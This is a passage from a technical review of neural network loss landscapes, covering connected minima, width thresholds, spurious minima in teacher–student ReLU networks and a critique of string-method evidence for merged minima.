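- **Handwritten digits (MNIST).** Networks with three convolutional layers of 32 filters tended to be fairly dropout stable, although training had not used dropout. For each amount of removal, the experimenters tried 20 random subsets and kept the best. Networks only a few filters wide also reached low loss, so removing 20% of the filters left enough room for a stepping stone.
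- **CIFAR-10.** A VGG-11 network trained with dropout had 95% training accuracy with dropout switched on and 99% with it off. Between two such networks, the loss stayed fairly low along the constructed path, while on the straight line it reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%.

The second test used more favourable conditions than ordinary training, because dropout pushes a network towards the required property. VGG-11 networks trained without dropout were similarly stable to noise in all but the first few layers.

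Spare width alone does not guarantee a connection. For any number of hidden units h, the same paper constructs a dataset that a teacher with two ReLU units can fit perfectly, but on which a student with h units has global minima separated by a barrier. The data allow two kinds of exact solution: one with two active units, whose output weights have opposite signs, and one that uses all h units, all with positive output weights. On any path from the second to the first, some output weight must reach zero while the others are still positive, and the paper proves that h − 1 units with positive output weights cannot fit the data. The second solution therefore has no spare neurons, even though two units are enough to fit the data. This result does not conflict with theorems that require more neurons than examples, because the dataset has more than 3h examples.

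### When neurons outnumber examples

With enough neurons, a network has spare ones at every point in the landscape, including at bad solutions. On N training examples, each hidden neuron produces a list of N values. If these lists are linearly dependent, the outgoing weights can change along the dependency without altering the network's output until one of them reaches zero. That neuron no longer affects the output, so its incoming weights can be changed without changing the loss. Repeating this step eventually gives N independent lists (or as many as the nonlinearity allows), and adjusting the output weights alone can then reach the lowest loss. The loss is convex in those weights, so it does not rise along a straight line to that minimum.

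This is why a width of N is enough to rule out spurious valleys in a network with one hidden layer. Venturi and colleagues proved this for any continuous nonlinearity. They also give a more general condition, which replaces N with the dimension of the space of functions that the hidden neurons can span on the data. This dimension is never larger than N. For some nonlinearities it is small however much data there is, and special arguments reduce the required width further. With squared error, linear networks have no spurious valleys at any width or depth. Networks of squaring units with a single output have none once the width is at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of inputs (17 units for eight inputs).

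For ReLU and sigmoid units, which span an infinite-dimensional space, the same paper proves that no width rules out spurious valleys. With at least two inputs, some data distribution produces such valleys at any given width, and they can be arbitrarily bad. For any chosen increase in loss, training that starts in part of the valley must raise the loss by at least that much to reach a global minimum. This does not conflict with the theorem about N examples, because the data here come from a continuous distribution that no finite-width network can fit exactly.

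These distributions are worst cases. Venturi's group also studied typical cases, for ReLU-like units whose incoming weights start at random, and showed that a path on which the loss never rises usually leads to within λ of the best possible loss. The width needed grows roughly as 1/λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Practical networks may well be wide enough for moderate λ. However, the path changes only the output weights, and Venturi's group notes that training all the weights generally works better at a given width.

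A loss without spurious valleys can still have several disconnected sets of global minima. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* gives conditions that rule this out for fully connected networks of any depth. It first assumes that the N input vectors are linearly independent, the layers narrow towards the output, and the nonlinearity is invertible, as leaky ReLU is (it has a small positive slope for negative inputs). Every sublevel set is then connected. The proof takes two networks in the same sublevel set and moves them along constant-loss paths until they differ only in the first layer. It then changes each first layer so that the network's outputs move in a straight line towards a common target with lower loss.

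Training examples can be linearly independent only if there are at least about as many input dimensions as examples. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input dimensions and 50,000 training images, so its images cannot be linearly independent. The outputs of a wide hidden layer can be, even when the inputs are not, and the later layers take those outputs as their input. This is why the theorem for arbitrary data requires a first hidden layer with 2N neurons for N examples. For CIFAR-10 that is 100,000 neurons, far more than a fully connected layer usually has.

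### Critical widths under weight decay

Weight decay removes many of the flat directions these proofs rely on. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2025), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a single output and weight decay. They rewrote the training problem as an equivalent convex problem. When the loss is strictly convex, the solutions to this convex problem form a polytope, a connected shape with flat faces. A network with m neurons can reach only the solutions that use at most m active neurons, and this limit can split the set of reachable solutions into disconnected pieces.

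Two critical widths determine how the pieces join. The smaller, m*, is the lowest number of neurons in any optimal solution. The larger, M*, is the highest number in an optimal solution with no linear redundancy among its neurons. As the width m grows, the set of optimal solutions changes in stages:

- At m = m*, it is a finite set of isolated points.
- From m* + 1, splitting makes some solutions part of a continuous set.
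- At M*, at least one isolated solution remains.
- From M* + 1, no solution is isolated, and every solution is connected to its own reorderings.
- From the smaller of m* + M* and N + 1, all optimal solutions are connected.

The smallest example has two data points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with the correct answer 1, and a penalty strength of 0.1. The penalty lowers the optimal output at both points from 1 to 0.95, and two quite different networks produce this output with the same total loss. One has a single neuron and outputs 0.95 for every x. The other has two neurons, one active mainly on the left and the other on the right, and its output dips to 0.475 in the middle.

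| Neurons | Optimal solutions |
|---|---|
| 1 | One point, the constant function |
| 2 | A continuous set (the constant function, shared between two neurons) and two isolated points (the dipped function, in two orders) |
| 3 | One connected set |

With three neurons, the network can blend the two functions:

f(x) = 0.95·[1 − s + (s/2)·(ReLU(½ + (√3/2)x) + ReLU(½ − (√3/2)x))], with s from 0 to 1.

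The regularised training loss is exactly 0.0975 at every s, so the path is flat. The function still changes substantially between the data points, with the prediction at x = 0 falling from 0.95 to 0.475.

Kim and colleagues also prove that every sublevel set is connected once the width reaches N + 1, but practical networks rarely have that many neurons in a layer. With c outputs and squared error, a width of Nc + 1 guarantees a non-rising path to any global minimum, which is 500,001 neurons for ten classes and 50,000 images. The threshold m* + M* for connecting the optimal solutions could be much smaller on data that few neurons can fit, and algorithms can compute both critical widths. Kim and colleagues also point out that the uniqueness Şimşek's group assumes does not hold in their own setting. In the two-point example, the minimal solution is unique at width 1, but the dipped function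 is not a split version of it.

### Barriers that shrink with width

Other results allow a small barrier and bound how quickly it shrinks as the network widens, whatever the number of examples. Freeman and Bruna proved such a result for one hidden layer of m ReLU units, with squared error and a penalty on the absolute size of the output weights. They showed that a path connects any two solutions with loss at most λ, and that the loss along it exceeds λ by an amount that vanishes as m grows, at a rate they give as m^(−1/n), where n is the input dimension.

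The proof relies on the fact that, with enough units, some of their weight vectors in n-dimensional space must point in nearly the same direction. Merging those units, which is approximately the reverse of splitting a neuron, raises the loss only slightly and leaves spare neurons. The spare neurons are then set to form the best small network that fits in them, and the output weights are shifted to that network. Repeating these steps from the other end leads to the same small network, so the two paths meet.

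In high dimensions, crowding takes an enormous number of neurons. Halving m^(−1/n) requires 2^n times as many, or about a thousand times as many for ten inputs. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor has 925 digits. No practical width makes this guarantee useful for images, although real barriers may be far lower than the bound.

*Asymptotic Smoothing of the Lipschitz Loss Landscape in Overparameterized One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) extends the result to convex losses whose slope with respect to the output is bounded, including the cross-entropy used for classification. The step of the proof that bounds the total size of the output weights does not follow as written, but a simple repair works for any nonnegative loss. The optimal output weights do no worse than weights of zero, so their total size is at most the average loss at zero divided by the penalty strength.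 The repair changes a constant but not the conclusion.

Baturin also measured barriers with dynamic string sampling, which inserts trained networks wherever the loss along a straight segment is too high. The experiments compared networks of 20 and 200 hidden neurons on two small datasets. Moons has 1,000 synthetic points in two interlocking half-circles, and the other dataset has 30 measurements for each of 569 breast tumours. Each row of the table covers 200 pairs of independently trained networks. The last column gives the share of searches that reached the maximum depth without bringing the loss on every segment below the higher of the two endpoint losses.

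| Data | Neurons | Mean gap | Median gap | Largest gap | Unresolved searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 20 | 0.000056 | 0.000002 | 0.0017 | 99% |
| Moons | 200 | 0.000006 | 0.000002 | 0.00015 | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 0.00079 | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.0107 | 62% |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 0.00012 | 0 | 0.0015 | 41.5% |

The largest gap fell by a factor of 12 on Moons and 7 on the tumour data. A rank test on all the gaps showed a clear difference between the widths on the tumour data but not on Moons, where the medians are equal and a few pairs with large gaps account for the difference in means. Many searches were unresolved, so the gaps are upper limits on the true barriers, and part of the improvement could be because searches are easier in wider networks.

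The theorem does not explain a drop this large. Baturin bounds the gap by a multiple of m^(−ζ), where ζ is less than 1/n. With 30 inputs, ten times as many neurons shrink that bound by at most 7%, while the measured mean gap fell by 84%. The gaps were also tiny at 20 neurons. That width is far below the number of examples in either dataset, so the theorems whose width requirement depends on the number of examples do not apply.

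## Families of spurious minima in teacher–student ReLU networks

A ReLU network with no spare neurons, or only one, can have many spurious minima. Researchers understand these minima best in the teacher–student setting with ReLU units and every output weight fixed at 1. The teacher's M weight vectors v₁, …, v_M are perpendicular and have length 1, the student has K adjustable vectors w₁, …, w_K, and the loss is an average over standard Gaussian inputs:

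L = ½ E[(Σ ReLU(w_i·x) − Σ ReLU(v_m·x))²].

When K is at least M, the student can copy the teacher exactly, so every local minimum with positive loss is spurious.

### Why the overlaps determine the loss

Expanding the square gives a sum of averages that each involve two units. For two vectors w and v at an angle θ,

E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)] = (‖w‖‖v‖/2π)·[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

The loss therefore depends only on lengths and angles, which can be computed from the overlaps (order parameters) Q_ij = w_i·w_j and R_im = w_i·v_m. For example, halfway through the previous section's direct swap of two units, every entry of Q and R is ½, and the formula gives the same loss as we found there, 1/4 − 1/(2π).

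With K = M = 17, R has 289 entries and Q has 153 distinct ones, so 442 numbers determine the loss, whatever the input dimension. A student with 784 inputs has 13,328 weights.

The overlaps also determine how training proceeds. The gradient for each student unit is a weighted sum of the student and teacher vectors, with weights that depend only on Q and R. Huang and colleagues could therefore follow gradient descent with very small steps by solving equations for Q and R alone. Q and R stop changing at a stationary point.

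### A proof by computer

Gradient descent only ever gets close to a minimum, so a run that stalls at a positive loss does not prove that a spurious minimum exists. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, closed this gap. Suppose that at the final point the gradient has length at most ε, the loss curves upwards by at least λ in every direction, and B bounds its third derivatives nearby. At a distance r from that point, the loss is then higher by at least

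r(λr/2 − Br²/6 − ε).

If ε is small enough, this is positive for some small r. The lowest point in the ball of radius r then lies in its interior, so it is a local minimum. Safran and Shamir checked the conditions with arithmetic of guaranteed precision, and in every verified case the true minimum was within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the computed point. Their proof covers K = M from 6 to 20, and K = M + 1 for M = 8 and M = 10 to 19. It extends to any larger number of inputs and, when there are enough inputs, to nearly all randomly chosen teachers.

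The smallest example has six units in each network and a loss of 0.025. One student unit is reversed, pointing against the teacher unit it should have copied. The table shows the overlaps, with that teacher unit labelled "missed".

| | With its own teacher unit | With the missed teacher unit | With each other teacher unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed student unit | −0.60 | (the same unit) | 0.22 |
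| Each of the other five | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.05 |

### How the other units compensate

Huang and colleagues explain the trap as compensation: the other units adjust to offset the reversed unit's error, which brings the gradient to zero and keeps the reversed unit from turning round. An identity shows why this works so well for ReLU:

ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z.

A student unit that points exactly opposite to its teacher unit gives the right output except for a missing linear term, z, where z is the teacher unit's input before the ReLU. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, every unit has a linear part, and the other student units can supply most of the missing term by tilting slightly towards that teacher unit. In the six-unit example, the overlaps with the teacher unit add up to 5 × 0.308 − 0.602 = 0.94, close to the teacher's value of 1. The remaining error comes from the |z| terms. In a larger network,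 more units share the tilt, so each moves less and a single reversed unit adds less to the loss.

Results with other activation functions fit this explanation. Leaky ReLU obeys a similar identity, and Huang's group found reversed units with it too. With the error function, an S-shaped curve, reversing a unit flips the sign of its whole output, which linear terms cannot correct. The group found no reversed units in that case, though they tried only a few random initialisations.

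### Symmetry and the families

The 36 weights of the six-unit example take only five distinct values. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, explain this pattern through symmetry. If the teacher's vectors lie along the input axes, reordering the input coordinates leaves the loss unchanged, just as reordering the units does. The perfect solution stays the same under all 720 reorderings that permute the six units and the six coordinates together, while the spurious minimum stays the same only under the 120 that leave the reversed unit in place.

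Arjevani and Field found that the spurious minima reached by training generally keep a large part of the perfect solution's symmetry. This remained true when they doubled the length of half the teacher's vectors and when they drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, but not when they drew them between 0 and 2.

Huang and colleagues sort the minima into families by k₁, the number of reversed student units. When K = M, they assume that all reversed units have the same overlaps, as do all the others. This leaves 11 unknowns:

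- **Six in R.** A reversed unit has one overlap with its own teacher unit, one with the teacher unit of another reversed unit, and one with the teacher unit of a correctly pointing unit. A correctly pointing unit has three corresponding overlaps.
- **Five in Q.** Each group has one squared length and one overlap between its members, and there is one overlap between the groups.

Setting the rates of change of these quantities to zero gives 11 equations. The six-unit example belongs to the family k₁ = 1, which has no second reversed unit and therefore two fewer unknowns.

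Any solution of the 11 equations is a stationary point of the full loss, because the gradient at a symmetric point has the same symmetry and so has no component that breaks it. The point may still be a saddle if the loss decreases in a direction that breaks the symmetry. The evidence that these points are minima therefore comes partly from training runs that start from random weights without this symmetry and still end at these points.

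For M = 17, Huang's group solved the equations numerically and compared the loss of each family with the final losses of 10,000 training runs. The runs clustered at separate loss levels, and the predicted losses matched the histogram peaks for K = 17 and also for K = 18, where the equations include extra unknowns for the added unit. The loss levels are a stronger test than the block pattern, because the group had inferred the pattern from trained networks, while the equations have no parameters to fit. With randomly drawn teachers and 196 to 784 inputs, the peaks were broader but stayed centred on the predicted levels.

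Training does not find every family. *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani, 2023) describes one for K = M in which every student unit is reversed, so k₁ = M. These points are local minima at essentially every network size, but gradient descent from standard random starts never finds them. Their loss approaches ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18 as the network grows, whereas the loss of the known families that training does find shrinks in proportion to 1/M. Because these minima are stable with every unit reversed, the suggestion by Huang's group that adding reversed units eventually makes a configuration unstable may be true of the families they observed, but it is not true in general.

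### When an extra neuron opens a way down

Neuron splitting turns some spurious minima into saddles, as the previous section noted. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, worked out when this happens. Split unit w_i into αw_i and (1 − α)w_i, then add a small vector u to the first part and subtract it from the second. The two vectors still add up to w_i, but the parts now switch on for slightly different inputs. For u of length 1, the curvature of the loss along this movement works out as

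(c − ½)/(α(1 − α)),

where c is the curvature the loss had when the original unit moved in direction u. At a strict minimum c is positive, but if it is below ½ for some u, the split network has a way down.

Safran and colleagues proved that at least one unit has such a direction at any spurious minimum where K is at most M and the lengths of the student's vectors sum to at most M. In the six-unit example they sum to 5.98. Adding an idle unit instead of splitting one also means the point is no longer a local minimum. The researchers could not prove that the length condition always holds, so they tested it by running gradient descent at least 500 times for each size from 6 to 100. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any of its units produced a saddle.

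The theorem describes what happens to the old minima. A wider network may also have new ones, as Safran and colleagues acknowledge. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, showed that it does by following whole families as the network grows. With the same number of inputs as teacher units, they obtained these results:

- One extra neuron removes the family in which every unit is reversed. The lowest curvature in the directions that matter falls from about 0.09 to about −0.0075 in large networks, so the way down is very gentle.
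- The family with the symmetry of the six-unit example exists from M = 6 when K = M. With one extra neuron there are still minima with this symmetry from M = 8, and with two there are none.

Safran and Shamir found a minimum of the second kind with eight teacher units and nine student units. Seven student units nearly match their teacher units, while the other two have negative overlaps with the eighth teacher unit, −0.19 and −0.49. The loss curves upwards in every direction from this minimum, so no flat path leads away from it.

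A central claim by Huang and colleagues is that the family k₁ = 1 disappears at K = M + 1. They found no stable solution of this kind, and none of their training runs ended in one. The nine-unit minimum does not contradict this claim, because it has two reversed units. But its student still misses only one teacher unit, as in the six-unit example, so adding one neuron does not remove every minimum with a single missed teacher unit. Training rarely reaches such minima. For M = 8, 10, 11 and 12, only one to three of every 1,000 runs by Safran and Shamir at K = M + 1 ended in a spurious minimum.

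### How often training ends in each family

The table shows where Huang's 10,000 random starts ended for a teacher with 17 units.

| Reversed units, k₁ | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The first extra neuron nearly eliminates the families with one or two reversed units and reduces the share with three, but the share with four rises. Huang and colleagues stress that the surviving minima are new and cannot be obtained by adding an idle neuron to a minimum of the narrower network. The splitting theorem therefore does not rule them out. The rows for K = 18 add up to 81%. The rest presumably includes runs that had not settled and families with more reversed units, since the group also shows minima with five and six at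 this width.

A second table in the same paper, which compares training methods with 10,000 starts each, gives a different result for K = 19. Ordinary gradient descent reached the global minimum in 77.50% of runs instead of 99.63%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because the standard error is below half a percentage point. The appendices do not explain it. One counts outcomes only for K = M and K = M + 1, and another gives the maximum number of training steps for those two cases but not for K = M + 2. Runs that stopped too early could have lowered the figure, but the paper does not confirm this.

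Other evidence supports the higher figure. The second table gives 99.48% at K = 19 when training also adjusts the output weights. Safran and Shamir, who ran 1,000 starts for each pair of sizes up to 20 units, found no spurious minima when the student had at least two extra neurons. The figures for K = 18 also disagree, but by less. The share reaching the global minimum is 59.29% in the first table, 64.18% in the second and 57.50% in an appendix.

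How much one extra neuron helps also depends strongly on the teacher's size. The table shows the share of runs that ended in spurious minima in each of the two studies.

| Teacher units, M | Student units, K | Safran and Shamir | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 34.6% | 33.27% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.1% | 1.93% |
| 17 | 17 | 89.7% | 86.79% |
| 17 | 18 | 20.9% | 36.88% |
| 19 | 19 | 93.4% | 92.54% |
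| 19 | 20 | 49.1% | 51.46% |

The two studies' results agree closely when the student has no extra neurons and less closely when it has one, perhaps because the studies drew their initial weights differently. In both, adding one neuron almost always keeps the student out of spurious minima when the teacher has 10 neurons, but about half the runs still get trapped when the teacher has 19.

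## Do spurious minima merge into connected manifolds?

Adding one neuron to the teacher–student network of the previous section removes some spurious minima but not others. In April 2026, the first version of a preprint by Huang and colleagues claimed that the extra neuron also makes isolated spurious minima merge into connected manifolds. A network at a bad solution could then change its weights a great deal without changing its loss. Their evidence came from the string method. A revised version in May omitted both the strings and the claim, and a thesis in June described strings with a different shape. The claim is correct for some of the solutions it covers, but those solutions stop being minima when the neuron is added.

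### The claim in April, May and June

Each string joined two copies of one solution that differ only in the order of the student's neurons. If a solution has overlaps R and Q, and P is a permutation matrix, the copy has overlaps PR and PQPᵀ and the same loss. The April strings crossed a loss barrier between the copies when K = M but stayed flat when K = M + 1. Huang and colleagues concluded that the isolated minima had expanded into connected sets.

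An appendix to the April version reports less uniform results. It follows four strings between copies of a solution with two reversed units (k₁ = 2) at K = M + 1. Each string swaps a different pair of neurons.

| Neurons that change places | Loss along the string |
|---|---|
| Two of the same kind | Flat |
| The extra neuron and a reversed one | Falls to about zero |
| A correctly pointing neuron and a reversed one | Falls to about zero |
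| The extra neuron and a correctly pointing one | Rises over a visible barrier |

The appendix calls these minima "clustered" rather than fully connected, but still claims that flat directions are enough to show that the isolated minima "merge into continuous manifolds".

The May version, prepared for ICML 2026, reports no strings in its main text and does not cover the string method in any of its eight appendices. It keeps the findings about families of spurious minima described in the previous section and leaves a sharper description of the overall geometry to future work. It does not mention the earlier claim or explain why it was dropped.

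In a June master's thesis, *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Huang (2026) also used strings and again found barriers at K = M for every permutation tried. At K = M + 1, however, the interior images of several strings fell towards the basin of the global minimum, where the loss is about zero. The plotted strings belong to the families with two, three and four reversed units. Huang treats them as exploratory because the results depend on numerical details of the search, and does not discuss the flat strings reported in April or explain why the new ones look different.

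### Four different landscapes

Two copies of a solution can be connected in several quite different landscapes, only one of which contains a connected manifold of spurious minima.

| Landscape | Loss on a path between two copies | Training that starts nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Connected global minima | Zero throughout | Reaches zero loss |
| Connected saddles | Constant and positive, with ways down at the sides | Escapes, perhaps slowly |
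| A flat valley of spurious minima | Constant and positive, with no way down at the sides | Stays stuck |
| Shallow basins beside the global one | Rises slightly, falls to about zero, then returns over a second rim | Stays stuck unless a large step or noise carries it over the rim |

A plot of the loss along a string cannot distinguish connected saddles from a flat valley, because the plot is flat in both cases. They differ in how the loss changes when the network's parameters move off the string.

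The global minima are easy to connect. A student with one extra neuron can always free a neuron while keeping the loss at zero, and the neuron moves described earlier then connect all the orderings. This can be shown algebraically, without computing a string.

### Solutions with an idle neuron

Adding an idle neuron, whose weights are all zero, to a spurious minimum at K = M allows the same neuron moves to connect all orderings of the neurons at exactly the same loss. The correct string between two such orderings is therefore flat.

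These endpoints are no longer minima, though, as a short calculation shows. Let f be the student's output and f* the teacher's, and give the idle neuron a small weight vector su, where u has length 1. The loss changes by

s·E[(f − f*) ReLU(u·x)] + s²/4.

If the average in the first term is negative for any direction u, even a very small neuron lowers the loss. Suppose the inputs have a dimension to spare, so that u can be perpendicular to every student and teacher vector. For each such vector w, the formula for two ReLU units then gives an average of ‖w‖/2π. The teacher's vectors all have length 1, so the total is

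(Σ‖w_i‖ − M)/2π.

This is negative whenever the lengths of the student's vectors add up to less than M, which is essentially the condition that Safran, Yehudai and Shamir used in their theorem on splitting neurons. In the six-unit example from the previous section the lengths add up to 5.98, so the slope is about −0.003. (The May version estimates the sum as roughly M − k₁, which would be 5 here. The true figure also meets the condition, but only just.)

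A better direction for the new neuron is towards the teacher unit that the student has missed, where the slope is about −0.033, calculated from the rounded overlaps in the earlier table. If the other six neurons stay fixed, the best length for the new neuron is about 0.066, which lowers the loss of 0.025 by about 0.001. The other neurons can then adjust as well.

So the loss falls as soon as the idle neuron starts to grow. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss can fall there in proportion to s rather than s², which means the point isn't an ordinary saddle. Further along the flat path, where two neurons share one role, the points are ordinary saddles in every case that Safran's group tested. Their formula for the curvature has the same sign however the two neurons divide the role, so if the loss can decrease at one division, it can decrease at all of them.

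The April claim is half right for these solutions. The isolated points become part of a connected set of constant loss, but that set consists of saddles and kinks that training can escape.

### Solutions that use every neuron

The spurious minima that training still reaches at K = M + 1 do not come from adding an idle neuron to a narrower network. All their neurons are active, so there is no empty slot for the first neuron move. No known construction gives a flat path, so the strings are the only evidence that one exists.

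The minima that Safran and Shamir verified for K = M + 1, including those for M = 17, also give a reason to doubt this. The loss curves upwards in every direction at each of them, so any path leaving one must first rise. If a string from such a minimum looks flat, the rise must be too low or too narrow to show up at the images. A truly flat string must start at a solution that has a flat direction. Checking the curvature at the endpoints would distinguish between these two cases.

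The barrier on the fourth string in the April appendix is only an upper bound, and the other strings in the same appendix lead to a lower one. Write E for the extra neuron, R for a reversed one and C for a correctly pointing one. Three exchanges swap E and C:

(E, R, C) → (R, E, C) → (C, E, R) → (C, R, E).

The first and last steps exchange the extra neuron with a reversed one, and the middle step exchanges a reversed neuron with a correctly pointing one. The April strings for both kinds of exchange fell to about zero. The loss does not depend on the order of the neurons, so the same paths can be reused wherever the neurons are. Joined together, these paths connect the endpoints of the fourth string without crossing its barrier.

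The four strings therefore do not show that the minima are clustered. If no large bumps are missing from the plots of the falling strings, all orderings of the solution are connected by paths whose loss stays close to the solution's own. But these paths run through the low-loss region around the global minimum, so they do not form a manifold of spurious minima. Two reversed neurons can also swap places this way, through three exchanges with the extra neuron.

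This agrees with the June strings, and both suggest shallow basins beside the global one. The loss must rise at least slightly on any path out of a strict minimum, and Huang did find small peaks near the endpoints of the string with four reversed units, though they are too small to see clearly in the plot. The thesis doesn't give their heights, and interprets them as a sign that the basins are narrow or fragile.

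In the 10,000 training runs with 17 teacher and 18 student units, about 22% ended in the families with two, three or four reversed units. Basins that attract so many random starts must be large overall, but they can still have a low rim in a few directions that ordinary gradient descent never follows. A string may find such a direction because it pulls its images away from the endpoint.

Huang suggests that the noise in stochastic gradient descent could help a network cross these rims more easily, but does not test this. Any such help would require fairly large steps, because Huang and colleagues show that the noise terms vanish when the learning rate becomes very small as the number of inputs grows. Stochastic training then follows the same route as ordinary gradient descent.

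### Measuring distance between sets of overlaps

All these strings run through the space of overlaps (Q, R) rather than the space of weights. If the network has at least M + K inputs (35 for 17 teacher and 18 student units), any continuous path of valid overlaps corresponds to a continuous path of weights with the same losses.

The difficulty is spacing the images. The string method needs a distance between neighbouring images, and many different weight settings share the same overlaps. Huang and colleagues split each student's weights into a part within the space spanned by the teacher's vectors, which R determines, and a remainder perpendicular to it. They then treat the remainders of two images as independent random vectors. In high dimensions such vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so their overlap drops out, and the distance D between two images is given by

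D² = Tr(Q₁ + Q₂ − R₁R₂ᵀ − R₂R₁ᵀ),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

The exchange of two neurons, (A, B) to (B, A), shows how the formula behaves. The endpoints have no remainder, and the formula gives their true distance, 2. Now average the overlaps of the endpoints to get the midpoint of a straight string. Each student unit there has length 1 and an overlap of ½ with each teacher unit, and the two student units are perpendicular to each other. This network is not the midpoint of the straight line between the weights, where both units equal (A + B)/2. Its loss is

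1/3 − (√3 − 1)/π ≈ 0.100,

compared with 0.091 on the line between the weights. Its units also have large remainders. The formula treats even two identical images as having independent remainders, so it gives the distance from this midpoint to itself as √2.

The preprint's April appendix and the thesis both acknowledge that the formula overestimates short distances, but argue that this doesn't matter because the distance only determines where the images lie along the path. That is correct for a continuous curve, but with a finite number of images, the spacing also determines which bumps the plot can miss. If the distance from an image to itself is s on one stretch of the string and zero on the rest, repeated respacing crowds images into that stretch until neighbouring images elsewhere are about s apart. Adding more images does not close these gaps. The problem shrinks if the remainders approach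 zero as the string relaxes, as they do when training reaches one of the verified minima.

Respacing causes a second problem. The program draws a smooth cubic curve through the current overlaps and takes new images at equal distances along it. This curve can overshoot and produce overlap matrices that no network could have, whereas straight-line interpolation between valid overlaps always gives overlaps that are possible with enough inputs. Huang notes that the interpolated images do not come from a real trajectory of the weights, and that the program usually respaced after every step, which added a new interpolation error each time.

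A string with too few images could cut across a curved valley or miss a narrow transition. Too many images put neighbours so close together that small errors from the descent and respacing steps built up, and in flat regions this could change the string's overall behaviour.

Huang found the endpoints by solving the equations for the stationary points to high precision in Mathematica, then exported the solutions to a Python program. There the residual, the largest rate at which any overlap was still changing, rose to about 10⁻⁶ in some cases. In a basin with a curvature of 0.001, a slope of 10⁻⁶ puts a point about 0.001 away from the bottom, where its loss is only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ too high, so the point could still drift even though its loss would look right.

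The remedy was to run the training equations from each endpoint before starting the string. In a typical case, the residual fell to 1.704 × 10⁻⁹ while the loss stayed at 0.0117. This improves the endpoints but does not reduce errors between the images.

### Pushing a solution and letting it relax

A more direct way to tell a minimum from a saddle is to push the network off the point and see where training takes it. Huang and colleagues did this for their K = M solutions, and the test remains in the May version:

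1. Start at a spurious minimum of the network with K = M, either unchanged or with idle neurons added.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
3. Run gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01.
4. Measure how far the result is from the starting point, and average over 20 draws of the noise.

They perturbed the weights because arbitrary changes to Q and R could produce overlaps that no network can have. With no extra neurons and small σ, the network ended within 0.001 of where it started. They attributed the remaining distance to the limited number of steps and counted these points as stable. With one or more extra neurons, the network moved away even when the noise was small.

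This agrees with the calculation above and is convincing for these solutions. However, distance is a poor measure in general. In a flat valley of spurious minima, a push along the valley floor would move the network to another point with the same loss, where it would stay. The distance would remain positive even though the network was as stuck as before. A test for flat valleys therefore needs the final loss as well. The appendix to the April version describes the recorded quantity as a gap in loss, while the caption of the published plot describes a distance.

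The caption also gives a run length of 1,000 steps, while the appendix gives 100,000. For the six-unit example, 1,000 steps are more than enough. If only the new neuron moves, and it points towards the missed teacher unit, it gets most of the way to its best length of 0.066 within a few hundred steps. Other descent directions are much less steep. With the downward curvature of about 0.0075 that Arjevani and Field found for the fully reversed family, a small displacement grows by 8% in 1,000 steps but about 1,800-fold in 100,000, so a saddle could look like a minimum after the shorter run.

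The test started only from solutions of the narrower network, so it provides no evidence about the families that use every neuron. The best evidence that those families are stable is that training from random starts keeps ending in them. Perturbing their solutions by different amounts, resuming training and recording the final loss would show how high the loss barriers around them are.

### Stable stretches and flat channels to infinity

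Flat valleys of spurious minima exist in some other small networks. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose output weights are also trained. There, splitting a neuron at a critical point gives a line of critical points with equal loss. Most such lines consist of saddles, but some contain a stretch of local minima with saddles at its ends, which they call a plateau saddle.

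In networks of up to five neurons without bias terms (adjustable constants added to each neuron's input), between 10% and 30% of training runs got stuck on such a stretch. These runs could be identified by pairs of neurons with identical incoming weights, and by losses that exactly matched those of smaller networks. Moving along the stretch would eventually lead to a saddle and a way down, but the gradient is zero, so training doesn't move along it. Adding biases removed almost all the stable stretches, so they are probably rare in practice.

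The same paper describes a structure that is easier to mistake for a flat valley. In a channel to infinity, the incoming weights of two neurons grow ever more alike while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Let the incoming weights be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ has length 1, and let the output weights be c/2 + a/2ε and c/2 − a/2ε. As ε shrinks, the two large outputs almost cancel, and the pair's combined output approaches

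cσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x),

where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity σ. The second term is a gated linear unit: a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate that opens and closes. No finite pair of ordinary neurons produces it exactly, so the loss can keep falling as the weights grow.

The loss falls extremely slowly. At small ε the pair's output differs from its limit by an amount proportional to ε², so the remaining gap in the loss usually also shrinks in proportion to ε², while the output weights grow as 1/ε. With gradient descent in very small steps, each doubling of the output weights then takes about sixteen times as long as the one before and removes only three quarters of the remaining gap. A training curve at this stage looks as if it has levelled off at a minimum.

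Martinelli and colleagues therefore identified channels by three signs: large output weights, at least two neurons with nearly equal incoming weights, and updates that mostly change those neurons' parameters. Training from standard random initialisations reached channels in every regression dataset they tried, and did so more often when the target function was rough. Losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. Channels also appeared in every layer of networks with three hidden layers. Some channels involved more than two neurons and so had several nearly flat dimensions.

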